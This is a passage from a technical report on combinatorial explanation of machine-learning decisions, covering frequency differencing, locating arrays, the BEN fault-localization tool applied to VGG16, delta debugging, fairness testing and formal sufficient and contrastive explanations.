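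This calculation understates how easily a unique triple can arise by chance, because real features aren't coin flips. Only two non-reptiles share Testudo's combination of four legs and no teeth. If an irrelevant third feature divided animals evenly, there would be a 1 in 4 chance that both differed from Testudo on it, making the triple unique. If all 14 remaining features were like that, chance alone would produce three or four unique triples from this one pair. The actual features don't divide animals evenly, so this is only a rough guide, but six unique triples out of 560 is a weaker result than the coin-flip table suggests.

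Kuhn and colleagues warned that when there are too few observations for the number of possible combinations, some combinations may be associated with a class only by chance. They planned for later versions of the tool to report whether the data were sufficient.

Two checks need no special software. The first is to set some non-class cases aside and see which combinations are still absent when those cases are added back. In the coin-flip example, a second batch of 96 cases would almost certainly eliminate every lucky four-way combination, but about 10 of the five-way and 389 of the six-way combinations would remain. The second check is to shuffle the decisions among the cases and repeat the search. This breaks any real connection between features and decisions but leaves the features unchanged, so it shows how many distinguishing combinations the analyst should expect from luck in that table.

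### Comparing frequencies in circuits

Kuhn and colleagues subtract a combination's share of the non-class cases from its share of the class cases, a method they call combination frequency differencing (CFD). The difference shows how much more or less common the combination is inside the class than outside it. In their example, a combination that occurs in 40 of 100 class cases and 60 of 120 non-class cases has a difference of 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1.

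They applied it to physical unclonable functions, which are circuits that help authenticate devices. Such a circuit receives a string of bits, called a challenge, and outputs 0 or 1 depending on tiny manufacturing differences. The manufacturer records some of the outputs and can later check a device by repeating those challenges. An attacker who can predict the outputs can imitate the device, so no combination of challenge bits should make either output much more likely.

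Kuhn and colleagues used challenges with answer 1 as the class set and those with answer 0 as the non-class set. With 64-bit challenges, there are 8,064 possible pairs of bit values. They compared the differences for five designs with the accuracy of nine machine-learning algorithms at predicting the answers. The spread in the table is the gap between the largest positive and largest negative differences across all pairs.

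| Design | Spread of pair differences | Average accuracy of the nine algorithms | Best algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | 0.489 | 86.7% | 99.7% |
| Neural network | 0.383 | 63.6% | 65.4% |
| 8-bit shift register | 0.309 | 62.6% | 76.7% |
| 32-bit shift register | 0.248 | 57.3% | 71.0% |
| Uniform distribution | 0.216 | 56.8% | 60.7% |

The spread ranks the five designs in the same order as the average accuracy, so a designer can use it to compare them without training a model. The ranking is less reliable for the best algorithm, which is the one an attacker would use. The neural network design has the second-largest spread, but only the uniform design resisted the best attack better. The pair frequencies evidently miss some of the weakness in the shift registers.

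In the 8-bit shift register, nearly all the pairs with the largest differences include bit 56. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that this is because 56 is a multiple of 8, which puts the bit just before the last register, but they did not trace the pattern to the hardware. When almost every pair containing one bit shows a large difference, the simplest explanation is that the bit has an effect by itself, which then appears in every pair that includes it. Looking at the single bits first would show whether this is so. An analyst should look for minimal combinations for the same reason.

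### Using the combinations to classify cases

If distinguishing combinations characterise a class, they should also predict which new cases belong to it. Kuhn and colleagues tested this with a simple classifier that counts how many of a new case's combinations are distinguishing for the class and how many for the non-class set. It assigns the case to the side with the larger count and leaves ties unclassified. They used four-way combinations and compared the results with those of the same nine algorithms and a baseline that ignores the features.

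The classifier correctly predicted 95.3 percent of the arbiter circuit's outputs but did poorly on the other circuits. Its accuracy for the 8-bit shift register was 54.7 percent, slightly below the baseline of 55.6 percent. The evaluation also included seven public data sets.

| Data set | Cases | Features | CFD classifier | Other algorithms | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 286 | 9 | 97.0% | 72.0–76.9% | 76.2% |
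| Soybean disease | 684 | 31 | 98.6% | 92.9–99.1% | 84.5% |
| Diabetes | 768 | 8 | 99.2% | 67.4–72.8% | 52.2% |
| Credit | 1,000 | 20 | 99.1% | 94.9–96.3% | 96.3% |
| Mushrooms | 5,644 | 22 | 100% | 96.3–100% | 61.8% |
| Coupons | 12,684 | 25 | 73.0% | 64.4–75.7% | 56.9% |
| Heart disease | 47,786 | 21 | 75.5% | 74.1–76.7% | 50.0% |

On the two largest data sets, the classifier does about as well as the established algorithms, which is respectable for a method that only counts. Its results for breast cancer and diabetes are hard to believe. It made almost no mistakes on either, while all nine algorithms scored below 77 percent on breast cancer and below 73 percent on diabetes.

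Kuhn and colleagues mention overfitting as a possible problem, since a four-way combination uses about half the features in these two data sets. But overfitting normally lowers accuracy on new cases, and they report testing on a third of the cases, which they had held back from training. Scores this high would be easier to explain if the test cases had influenced the choice of combinations. Small tables contain many combinations that occur only once, and these would then identify individual test cases. The draft does not make clear whether this happened, so somebody would need to repeat the experiment before relying on those two figures. The mushroom result also needs checking, because the appendix reports a run with 67 errors in 1,920 cases, or 96.5 percent accuracy.

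On the heart disease data, accuracy rose from 73.3 percent with pairs to 75.0 percent with triples and 75.5 percent with four-way combinations, then fell to 73.8 percent with five-way ones. Larger combinations eventually seem to add more noise than information, even with tens of thousands of cases.

### Choosing which features to keep

Badorf and colleagues used CFD to reduce the number of features, in a full paper at the 2026 combinatorial testing workshop of ICST, a software testing conference. They report that CFD performed about as well as principal component analysis and was easier to explain. They also investigated how the distinguishing combinations in the training and validation data affect the finished model.

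Distinguishing combinations are easier to explain than the results of principal component analysis because they refer to the original features. The analyst can keep the features that occur in them, drop the others and say why. Principal component analysis replaces the original features with new variables, each a weighted mixture of the old ones. A loan model might end up with a variable that is part income, part age and part debt, and the bank would still have to collect all three.

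CFD's comparable performance to standard principal component analysis is less impressive because CFD uses the class labels and principal component analysis does not. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the data vary most, whether or not they are related to the decision. A harder test would compare CFD with other methods that use labels to select features.

It is also hard to predict how a model will respond to the frequencies in its training data. In *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how skewed data affected several classical machine-learning algorithms trained on an open data set. Skew sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it, and adding more data did not always help. Standard measures of feature importance did not predict the effect. This was a pilot study with one data set, but it is a reason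 to retest a model after dropping features, even if the frequencies look clear.

### Explaining the data or explaining a model

In the tortoise example, Kuhn and colleagues supposed that an algorithm had labelled Testudo a reptile, without running one, and divided the animals by the classes recorded in the database. The triples therefore show how reptiles differ from the other animals in the database. The explanation would be the same for any model that labelled Testudo a reptile, even one that used only the tail.

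To explain a model, the analyst has to run it on every case in the table and form the class set from the model's own outputs, because the model may have learned a different pattern from the one in the recorded outcomes. Suppose that in a lender's records, past borrowers with a steady job and a clean payment record repaid their loans, but the lender's model approves people who have a clean record and live in the north of the city.

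| Steady job | Clean record | Lives in the north | Repaid | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | yes | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | no | yes | no | refuse |
| yes | no | no | no | refuse |
| no | yes | no | no | refuse |
| no | no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | no | no | no | refuse |

Suppose the first applicant asks why the model approved the loan. If the analyst divides the cases by the model's decision, the only distinguishing pair is "clean record, lives in the north". This is the rule the model uses, and the lender would want to know about it. If the analyst divides the cases by repayment instead, the only distinguishing pair is "steady job, clean record", which sounds reasonable but is not the rule the model uses.

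The third applicant, whom the model approved but who did not repay, is a worse case. If the analyst divides the cases by repayment, this applicant belongs to the non-class set, so every combination of the applicant's values occurs in that set and the method removes them all. Dividing by labels therefore leaves the model's false approvals unexplained, and these are often the decisions that people most need to understand.

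When a model is very accurate, the two ways of dividing the cases give nearly the same sets, but the model may not use the combinations that distinguish the class. In the June draft's example, a combination of temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide occurs only in occupied rooms, so it reliably indicates that someone is in the room. A model could still be reaching the right answer from a camera feed that the analyst left out of the input model.

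Khadka, Shree and colleagues (2024) found in *Assessing the Degree of Feature Interactions that Determine a Model Prediction* that combinations of only some of the features determined most predictions. This gives some support to looking for short explanations of models, and it is more relevant evidence than the fault counts from conventional software because it comes directly from models' predictions.

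Even with the model's outputs, the analyst cannot separate factors that always change together. Suppose the lender had only four records, in which everyone with a steady job lived in the north and everyone without one lived elsewhere. The table would then contain only the first, fourth, sixth and last rows. The model approved only the first applicant, and two pairs appear only in that applicant's row: "steady job, clean record" and "clean record, lives in the north". To find out which pair the model relies on, the analyst has to test it on an applicant with a steady job and a clean record who lives in the south, and see whether it still approves the loan.

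## Finding by experiment the combination that changes a decision

An analyst can experiment on one case, such as a photograph or an approved application, instead of comparing recorded cases. The analyst alters the case according to the rows of a covering array and runs the model on each version. A test fails if the output changes. The analyst then looks for an inducing combination, which makes every test containing it fail.

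Explaining a model's decision is easier than debugging software in one respect, because the analyst only has to compare two outputs, which a short script can do. A software tester needs to know the correct output, which can take a lot of work to determine.

### Covering is not locating

Suppose a model has three on/off factors and changes its output whenever x1 = 1 and x2 = 1. The four-test covering array 000, 011, 101, 110 is guaranteed to reveal the change, which occurs in test 110. But 110 contains three pairs of factor values, and none of them occurs in the other tests, so any of the three could be the cause. The analyst needs more tests to determine which one it is.

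| Extra test | Output | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | unchanged | rules out "x1 = 1, x3 = 0" |
| 010 | unchanged | rules out "x2 = 1, x3 = 0" |
| 111 | changed | supports "x1 = 1, x2 = 1" |

The third test is needed because, after the first two, the change might still depend on all three values in 110. Only 110 and 111 contain the pair "x1 = 1, x2 = 1", so after this test the analyst has tried both cases and the pair is certainly inducing. Larger inputs have too many cases to reach this certainty. With 20 on/off factors, any given pair appears in 262,144 different tests.

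Colbourn, Fan and Horsley point out in *Fault Location and Resolvable Set Systems* that a covering array can certify that a fault involving at most t factors is present, but that finding the fault is a separate problem. Seidel, Sarkar and colleagues note the same limitation in *Separating interaction effects using locating and detecting arrays* when engineers want to know which combinations affect a system's performance.

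### Arrays that locate the cause

One solution is to include the extra tests from the start. In a locating array, each possible cause would make a different set of tests fail, so the pattern of failures identifies the cause. In a detecting array, which meets a stricter condition, every combination that is not a cause occurs in at least one passing test. The analyst can then cross out every combination found in a passing test, which leaves only the cause. The designer of either array has to decide in advance how many causes to allow for and how many factors each cause can involve.

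For three on/off factors and a single cause of two factors, the smallest arrays are:

| Type of array | Tests | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Covering | 000, 011, 101, 110 | 4 |
| Locating | 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 | 6 |
| Detecting | all possible settings | 8 |

If the cause is "x1 = 0, x3 = 1", tests 001 and 011 in the locating array fail. Crossing out the pairs found in passing tests leaves three possible causes: the true one, "x1 = 0, x2 = 0" and "x2 = 1, x3 = 1". Only the true cause explains both failures alone, but the other two pairs would produce the same failures if both were causes, so the conclusion holds only if there is a single cause.

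With more factors, identifying the cause takes far fewer tests than trying every combination. A covering array of strength 3 is enough to identify any single cause made up of two factors. To rule out another pair, the analyst needs a test that contains that pair but not the cause. If the two pairs give a shared factor different values, any test containing the other pair will do. Otherwise, the cause includes a factor that the other pair lacks. The other pair and a different value of that factor form a 3-way combination, which an array of strength 3 must contain. For ten on/off factors, such an array needs 12 tests, compared with six for one that covers only pairs.

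Sometimes no number of tests can separate the combinations that cause a change from those that don't. If x2 can only be 0 or 1, and both "x1 = 1, x2 = 0" and "x1 = 1, x2 = 1" change the output, then every test with x1 = 1 changes it. That includes every test with "x1 = 1, x3 = 1", so no array can rule out that pair as a cause. It is simpler to say that x1 = 1 is the cause by itself.

Forbidden combinations create a similar difficulty, because they can rule out the test that would separate two suspected combinations. *Constrained locating arrays for combinatorial interaction testing* (2018) extends locating arrays to such cases and gives an algorithm that scales to problems of practical size. *Detecting arrays for effects of multiple interacting factors* (Colbourn and Syrotiuk, 2024) continues the work on detecting arrays for systems where many factors interact.

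A fixed array is useful when tests are slow and have to run in parallel. Most models run quickly, so it is usually better to choose each test based on the results so far.

### How BEN narrows down the suspects

*A Combinatorial Testing-Based Approach to Fault Localization*, by Ghandehari, Lei and colleagues, describes a tool that works this way. The tool is called BEN, after a Chinese word for "root cause", and needs a covering array of strength t with at least one passing and one failing test.

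1. BEN lists the t-way combinations that occur only in failing tests. These are the suspicious combinations. Every inducing combination in the tests is suspicious, but many suspicious combinations are innocent.
2. It gives each single value a score between 0 and 1, which is the average of three shares: the share of failing tests that contain the value, the share of tests with the value that fail, and the share of suspicious combinations that include it.
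3. It ranks the suspicious combinations. A combination moves up if its own values have a high average score, and also if the other values in a failing test that contains it have a low one. BEN ranks the combinations separately on these two criteria and adds the ranks.
4. For each of the top combinations, it creates new tests that contain the combination and otherwise use the least suspicious values available.
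5. If all the new tests for a combination fail, BEN reports it as inducing and stops. If one passes, the combination is no longer a suspect, and BEN updates the ranking and continues.
6. If no suspicious combinations of size t are left, BEN looks for combinations of size t + 1.

The search eventually ends, because a complete failing test is an inducing combination by definition. The user can also set a limit on size or effort, and BEN then reports the highest-ranked suspicious combination at that point.

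Ghandehari and colleagues illustrate the method with a four-input program that fails if a = 0 and c = 0, or if a = 0 and d = 3. Three of the 12 tests in a pairwise array fail, and nine pairs are suspicious. The value c = 0 occurs in four tests, including all three that fail, and in five of the nine suspicious pairs, so its score is (1 + 3/4 + 5/9) / 3 = 0.77. The table shows the six highest-ranking pairs.

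| Suspicious pair | Average score of the pair | Average score of the other values | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, c = 0 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 1 |
| b = 1, c = 0 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 2 |
| c = 0, d = 0 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 3 |
| c = 0, d = 3 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 4 |
| c = 0, d = 2 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 5 |
| a = 0, d = 3 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 6 |

BEN then tests the first pair with b = 0 and d = 1, which are the least suspicious values of the other two inputs. The test fails, and BEN reports "a = 0, c = 0". This is correct, although BEN has run only four of the eight possible tests that contain the pair. It never investigates the second cause, which ranks sixth.

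In larger experiments, Ghandehari and colleagues ran BEN on standard test programs with known faults, creating two new tests for each of the top five combinations. Where practical, they checked the results by running every possible test that contained a reported combination. For most programs, all of these tests failed. BEN typically needed 4 to 40 extra tests.

The exception was TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance program, where on average only 6 to 11 percent of the tests containing a reported combination failed. BEN had usually reached the size limit of six factors without confirming any combination, so it reported the best remaining candidate. An analyst explaining a model therefore needs to know whether BEN confirmed the combination it reported.

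A test array can reveal a failure caused by a combination of more factors than the array was designed to cover. Pairwise tests exposed five faulty versions of totinfo, a small statistics program, but the combinations that caused the failures had 4.8 factors on average. Every test also contains many combinations larger than pairs, and some of these will trigger a failure by chance. So if a pairwise array changes a model's output, the cause may involve more than two factors.

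BEN can also make the opposite error. Because it starts with combinations of size t, it will report a cause that involves only one factor as a pair with an irrelevant second value.

*BayesFLo* (2024) describes methods such as BEN as deterministic, because they select a few suspects without assigning probabilities. It proposes a Bayesian alternative, which would make it easier to tell a nearly certain cause from a best guess. BEN also leaves the user to run the new tests it generates. Bonn (2018), in *Automated Fault Localization for Combinatorial Testing*, developed a framework that automates the whole process for software. Automation should be even easier for a model, since comparing two labels requires no judgement.

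### The 2021 image study

Chandrasekaran and colleagues used BEN to explain the decisions of VGG16, an image classifier with 16 layers and 1,000 possible labels. They selected 50 photographs at random from a test set of 5,500 images in ImageNet, a large public collection. For each photograph, they first ran VGG16 on the blacked-out versions specified by a pairwise array. BEN then selected more versions to test until it found an inducing combination or the researchers stopped it.

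In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' worked example, which has 20 segments, BEN returned the combination "segment 10 masked, segment 12 masked, segment 17 kept". They then masked only segments 10 and 12 in the original photograph. The label changed, so they used the masked photograph as the explanation. It is a counterfactual explanation, which shows a change to the input that would have led to a different decision.

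Sometimes none of BEN's combinations changed the label of the original photograph. The researchers then went back to a failing test that contained one of these combinations. They masked the other segments from that test one at a time, starting with those closest to the combination, until the label changed.

| Result | Photographs |
|---|---|
| Combination alone, one segment masked | 6 |
| Combination alone, two segments masked | 16 |
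| Combination alone, three segments masked | 2 |
| Combination and one more segment | 8 |
| Combination and two more segments | 7 |
| Combination and three to five more segments | 5 |
| No combination found | 6 |

Of the 44 explanations, 28 masked no more than two segments. Each photograph required an average of 20 to 25 runs of the model, which takes very little compute.

Some of the new labels were closer to the originals than others. Masking three segments changed "sea lion" to "promontory", presumably because the animal disappeared and the landscape remained. Masking six changed "tiger" to "Egyptian cat", so VGG16 still classified the image as a cat. In another image, the label changed from "Arabian camel" to "sarong". The method treats all of these changes as the same kind of failure.

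### Why the combinations often fell short

The figure of 44 out of 50 overstates BEN's success. Once BEN has proposed a combination, the fallback procedure cannot fail, because if the researchers keep adding the masked segments from a failing test, they eventually recreate that test, whose label is already known to be different. The overall success rate therefore mainly measures how often BEN proposed a combination.

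The combination alone was enough to change the label for 24 of the 44 photographs, which is a more informative figure. For the other 20, the modified photograph contained the combination, with every segment masked or kept as the combination required, but its label did not change. The combination was therefore not inducing by BEN's own definition.

The main reason is probably that tests in a pairwise array typically mask about half the image. Suppose each of 20 segments contributes 5 points to the score for "tiger", and the model keeps that label as long as the score is at least 45. With ten segments masked, the score is 50 and the label stays the same. Masking two more reduces the score to 40, and the label changes. A pair of segments can therefore look decisive if it occurs only in heavily masked images. Masking only those two segments leaves a score of 90, well above the 45 needed to keep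 the label.

BEN's extra tests should have caught this. If BEN had tested the photograph with only the combination masked, the test would have passed and BEN would have discarded the combination. In the 20 unsuccessful cases, either the researchers stopped the search early or every confirming test also masked other segments. The second is likely because BEN fills the remaining positions with the least suspicious values. If a segment has little effect, chance determines whether "masked" or "kept" looks less suspicious after a dozen tests.

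This is reasonable for ordinary software, where a browser setting of "Firefox" is no more natural than "Chrome". But each segment of a photograph has an obvious default, which is to leave it unchanged. Requiring one of the confirming tests to leave every other segment unchanged would fix the problem and take only a single run.

The original photograph would also be useful as a test. Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention that BEN sometimes reports a combination such as "segment 1 kept, segment 4 kept", which leaves nothing to mask. Because the original photograph keeps every segment and has the original label, it rules out every combination made up only of kept segments. It would also provide a passing test for the two photographs in which every initial test changed the label, where BEN otherwise has none to use.

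For five of the six photographs without an explanation, all of BEN's extra tests passed. For the sixth, BEN stopped with a message that no suspicious pair existed. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suspect that BEN lacked the failing test it needs, and suggest using larger segments instead of raising the test strength. However, if any initial test had changed the label, its image would already have been a valid counterfactual, though perhaps with half its segments black.

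The study also didn't prove that its explanations were minimal. In the worked example, the researchers didn't try masking segment 10 or segment 12 alone. For the tiger, they added segments until the label changed, so the last one was necessary given the others, but some of the first five may not have been. Restoring each segment in turn would settle this in a few runs. The study did not use BEN's second phase, which does something similar to find faulty lines of code. That phase changes one value of the inducing combination at a time and looks for tests that pass.

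### Delta debugging

Another way to find a small explanation is to start with a large change known to change the decision and reduce it. Delta debugging works this way. Saarland University describes it as systematically narrowing down the circumstances of a failure until a minimal set remains. Programmers have used it to find the part of a web page that makes a browser fail and the keystrokes that crash a program.

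Suppose a lender approved one applicant and refused another, and the two differ in eight features. Unknown to the analyst, the model refuses the first applicant if features 3 and 6 both change to the second applicant's values. Delta debugging divides the eight changes into halves and tries each half alone. Neither half leads to a refusal, because features 3 and 6 are in different halves. The method then divides the changes into quarters and tries each quarter alone, then all the changes except that quarter. Whenever a smaller set still produces a refusal, the method continues with that set.

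| Changes that still produce a refusal | Changes the method can drop |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1 and 2 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 7 and 8 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 |
| 3, 5, 6 | 5 |
| 3, 6 | none |

This takes 16 runs of the model, while trying every subset of the eight changes would take 256. Undoing either remaining change restores the approval, so the analyst knows that both are necessary in this context, which the image study could not guarantee. A different, even smaller set might still exist, since the method follows only one path. The result also depends on which refused applicant is chosen, because features that the two applicants share cannot appear in it.

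*DeltaExplainer* (2022) uses delta debugging to generate counterfactual explanations. The paper tests the tool on eight models trained on real-world data sets and compares it with DiCE and GeCo, two established tools for the same task. In most cases, DeltaExplainer's explanations were better. What counts as better depends on the measure, since an explanation that changes the fewest features may require a change that an applicant can't make.

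A covering array is good at finding a picture that changes the label, and delta debugging could then restore as many segments as possible without changing the label back.

### Testing whether a protected attribute matters

Similar experiments can check whether a model discriminates by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity that should not affect the decision. NIST's publication list *Assured Autonomy and Explainable AI Papers* includes a 2022 workshop paper by Patel, Chandrasekaran and colleagues on a combinatorial approach to fairness testing.

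A simple test of this kind generates a covering array for all the other factors and runs each row once for every value of the protected attribute. The test fails if the decision changes between runs of the same row. With ten other on/off factors and two values for sex, a pairwise array needs six rows, so the test takes 12 runs. Unlike an explanation, which covers many factors in a single case, this test checks the effect of one factor across many cases.

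Suppose a lender's model refuses women who work part-time and have missed a payment, but approves men in the same situation. Changing only the sex of a typical applicant would miss this, because the typical applicant works full-time and pays on time. The pairwise array will include at least one row with part-time work and a missed payment. Running that row once as a woman and once as a man will produce different decisions, unless something else in the row, such as an enormous debt, makes the model refuse both. Covering each pair in several rows reduces the risk of missing the bias. After finding a failure, the analyst can use BEN to identify which circumstances make sex matter.

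A model can pass every test of this kind and still discriminate. If it uses postcodes as a substitute for ethnicity, changing the recorded ethnicity has no effect. Some changes also produce unrealistic applicants, such as a man whose employment history includes maternity leave.

### Several causes in one input

The label given to a photograph can have two separate, correct explanations. For example, masking either a stork's beak or its legs might change the label. BEN stops after confirming one explanation.

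Ghandehari and colleagues tested BEN on programs with two to ten faults and found that it generally needed fewer tests than on programs with one. This makes sense because more faults produce more failing tests and often smaller inducing combinations. One cause is therefore easier to find when there are several, but the user learns nothing about the others. To look for another, an analyst can add a constraint that forbids the combination already found, generate a new array and run BEN again. Once all the tests pass, no other cause of up to t factors remains, provided that no cause hides another.

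In the four-input program, "a = 0, d = 3" occurred in only one test. That test also contained the other cause, "a = 0, c = 0", so "a = 0, d = 3" looked like a side effect of it. More tests, or a constraint that excludes "a = 0, c = 0", would separate the two causes.

In other cases one change cancels another. Suppose a missed payment leads to a refusal unless the applicant has a guarantor. If an array includes an applicant with both, that test passes, and BEN removes "missed payment" from the suspects. BEN can still find the inducing combination, which is the pair "missed payment, no guarantor". An analyst who considered only single features would wrongly conclude that missed payments don't matter.

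One cause can also back up another. Lender B approves anyone with either a steady job or a clean record. If an applicant has both, removing either one doesn't change the approval, so changing one feature at a time suggests that neither is important. A pairwise array includes the case in which both are missing, so it reveals the refusal.

In image classification, counting every new label as a failure adds confusion because it mixes failures with different causes. If masking the stripes changes "zebra" to "horse" and masking the grass changes it to "tiger", BEN combines the two sets of failures. Counting only changes to one chosen alternative label is clearer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' own method doesn't aim for a specific label, but they mention SEDC-T, a method by Vermeire and Martens that removes segments until the model gives a label chosen beforehand.

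### Random outputs

BEN assumes that the same input always gives the same output. Many generative models violate this assumption because their output is partly random. BEN discards any combination that occurs in a passing test, so a single chance pass can remove the true cause from the list of candidates.

Suppose masking a pair of segments changes a model's output 90 percent of the time. In a pairwise array of 12 tests, each pair of values occurs about three times on average, and BEN might add two confirming tests. The chance that the output changes in all five tests is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59 percent, so BEN would reject the true cause 41 percent of the time.

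If the analyst runs every test five times and uses the majority result, a test that contains the cause will fail 99.1 percent of the time. This lowers the chance of losing the cause across five tests to about 4 percent, but takes five times as many runs. Using the majority result works only if the effect is strong. For a combination that raises the chance of a different output from 10 to 40 percent, the majority result would usually be a pass, so the analyst would have to compare failure rates instead, as with the frequency thresholds for recorded cases.

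The other option is to fix the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. Repeated runs then give the same result, and BEN works as designed. However, the explanation applies to that seed, and the same change to the input may have no effect with a different seed.

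## How strong a claim a combination supports

An analyst who says a combination explains a decision may be making any of four claims. The table lists each claim for a model that approved a loan to an applicant who has a clean payment record and lives in the north of the city.

| Claim | Meaning in this case | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Approval is more common among recorded applicants with both features | A count of the records |
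| Sufficiency | The model approves every possible applicant with both features | One such applicant whom the model refuses |
| Contrast | The model would have refused this applicant with a different record or address | Approval with every alternative record and address |
| Cause in the world | Having both features makes people more likely to repay | A study of borrowers, not of the model |

A distinguishing combination directly supports only an association. An inducing combination comes from experiments on the model, so it can support a contrast between the model's outputs with and without it. It also implies a kind of sufficiency, because it is supposed to change the output whatever else varies. A few tests are weak evidence for that. Neither kind shows what makes people repay.

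### Sufficient and contrastive sets

Researchers in formal explanation, which applies logic and automated proof to models, have defined sufficiency and contrast exactly. In these definitions, a model κ gives decision c to a case v.

- A set of features is sufficient if κ(x) = c for every possible input x that has the same values as v on those features.
- A set of features is contrastive if κ(x) ≠ c for at least one input x that has the same values as v on all the other features.

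A set of either kind is minimal if no smaller part of it would be enough. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) calls the minimal sets abductive and contrastive explanations. Adnan Darwiche and his co-authors call them sufficient reasons and necessary reasons.

A single run of the model can prove that a set of features is contrastive, but proving by testing that a set is sufficient would require trying every possible combination of values for the other features.

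In a hypothetical example, a lender's model approves anyone who has a guarantor or who has both a steady job and a clean record. One approved applicant has all three.

| Features | Sufficient? | Contrastive? |
|---|---|---|
| Job | no | no |
| Record | no | no |
| Guarantor | yes | no |
| Job, record | yes | no |
| Job, guarantor | yes, but not minimal | yes |
| Record, guarantor | yes, but not minimal | yes |
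| All three | yes, but not minimal | yes, but not minimal |

The minimal sufficient sets are {guarantor} and {job, record}. The minimal contrastive sets are {job, guarantor} and {record, guarantor}. Every minimal sufficient set shares a feature with every minimal contrastive set.

For any model, the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive set, and the minimal contrastive sets are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every sufficient set. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves this duality, which *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) traces to Raymond Reiter's earlier work on diagnosing faulty systems. Part of the reason is that a sufficient set and a contrastive set must overlap. If they didn't, someone could change the decision by altering the contrastive features while leaving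 the sufficient ones alone, which is impossible by definition.

Every feature in some minimal sufficient set is therefore also in some minimal contrastive set, and vice versa, but the two kinds of explanation group the features differently. For example, the guarantor alone is enough for this applicant's approval, but the applicant would still get the loan if only the guarantor were removed.

The duality also gives another way to find a smallest sufficient set, which is to collect contrastive sets and work out the smallest set that includes at least one element from each. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that this is often faster than searching for a smallest sufficient set directly. In the worked example from the 2021 image study, masking segments 10 and 12 changed the label. If blacked-out segments count as possible inputs, that single run is enough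 to establish that every sufficient set of segments for that photograph includes segment 10 or segment 12.

### Where the combinations fit

A minimal distinguishing combination is a minimal sufficient set if the analyst divides the cases by the model's own decisions, the combination never occurs in the non-class set, and the table contains every possible input. The earlier table of eight applicants met all three conditions, so "clean record, lives in the north" was enough to determine that model's decision.

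*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) notes that for complete tables like this one, algorithms can find explanations in polynomial time, so the work grows moderately with the size of the table. But the table doubles in size with each added yes/no feature. The 15 features in the tortoise example have 32,768 possible settings, while the database has about a hundred animals, and any of the missing rows could be an exception.

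A combination selected only because it is much more common in the class set may be far from sufficient for the decision. Suppose a model approves 100 of 1,000 applicants, and a combination occurs in 90 of those it approved and 180 of the 900 it refused. The combination is 4.5 times as common among approved applicants, but the model refuses two thirds of the applicants who have it.

The closest formal match to an inducing combination is the conjunctive counterfactual explanation described by Ignatiev and colleagues. It lists some features to change and others to hold fixed so that the decision is guaranteed to differ, whatever the remaining features are. At the lender above, an applicant with a steady job, missed payments and no guarantor would be refused. Changing the record to clean and keeping the job guarantees approval, with or without a guarantor. BEN's result "segment 10 masked, segment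 12 masked, segment 17 kept" has the same form but no such guarantee, and for 20 of the 44 explained photographs BEN's combination was not enough.

Ignatiev and colleagues measured how many features such a guarantee requires. They explained 3,755 predictions made by tree ensembles (models that add up the outputs of many decision trees) and small neural networks on 21 data sets with 7 to 60 features each. The median explanation changed only one feature in both kinds of model. The median total, including the features that had to stay fixed, was 8 for the tree ensembles and 19 for the neural networks.

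This suggests that the interaction rule may not carry over to neural networks, since no failure in the software studies needed more than six factors. The comparison is imperfect because these features could take any value in their range, while a segment in the image study is either kept or masked, which leaves less room for exceptions. The sets were also minimal only in the sense that no feature could be dropped from them, so smaller sets may have existed. Still, this evidence suggests that a combination of two or three factors would rarely hold without exception in a neural network.

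### Proving that a set is sufficient

To prove sufficiency without trying every input, formal methods use a verifier, a program that either finds an input that breaks a claim about the model or proves that none exists. A common procedure starts with all the features fixed and tries to free them one at a time. For the approved applicant with all three features, it could go like this:

1. Free the job. Could the model refuse anyone with a clean record and a guarantor? No, so the job stays free.
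2. Free the record as well. Could it refuse anyone with a guarantor? No, so the record stays free.
3. Free the guarantor as well. Now it could refuse someone, so the guarantor has to stay fixed.

The result is {guarantor}. If the procedure had freed the guarantor first, it would have ended with {job, record}. Testing each feature separately and freeing all that pass would be a mistake, because here every feature passes by itself. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that two features can be individually irrelevant but jointly critical.

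The procedure needs about one query per feature, and answering these queries is NP-hard for neural networks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) notes that verifiers often run into the exponential worst case. Verifiers therefore need time limits, and a query that times out gives no proof either way.

The table shows what recent methods achieved, with average sizes and times for one explanation.

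| Source | Model | Allowed variation | Size of sufficient set | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignatiev and colleagues | Tree ensembles | any value | 9 features | 1.5 seconds |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | Small network for handwritten digits | 5% of the brightness range | 114 pixels | 34 seconds |
| De Palma and colleagues | 17.2-million-parameter network for handwritten digits | 25% of the brightness range | 452 pixels | 4 hours |
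| De Palma and colleagues | Network of the same design for colour photographs | 6% of the brightness range | 731 pixels | 7 hours |

Only the tree ensembles and some small neural networks have guarantees over the whole input space. Ignatiev and colleagues obtained the neural network guarantees, and their largest network had 1,121 parameters. The image methods prove only that the decision stays the same under small changes to the free pixels. Blacking out one of those pixels completely can still change the decision, so these proofs do not establish what a masking experiment would show.

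The explanations for the largest networks are also too big to be much use to a reader. A digit image has 784 pixels, so 452 is more than half of them. In those runs, De Palma and colleagues found no input that changed the decision. The verifier failed to prove that the 452 pixels were irrelevant, but some of them may still be irrelevant.

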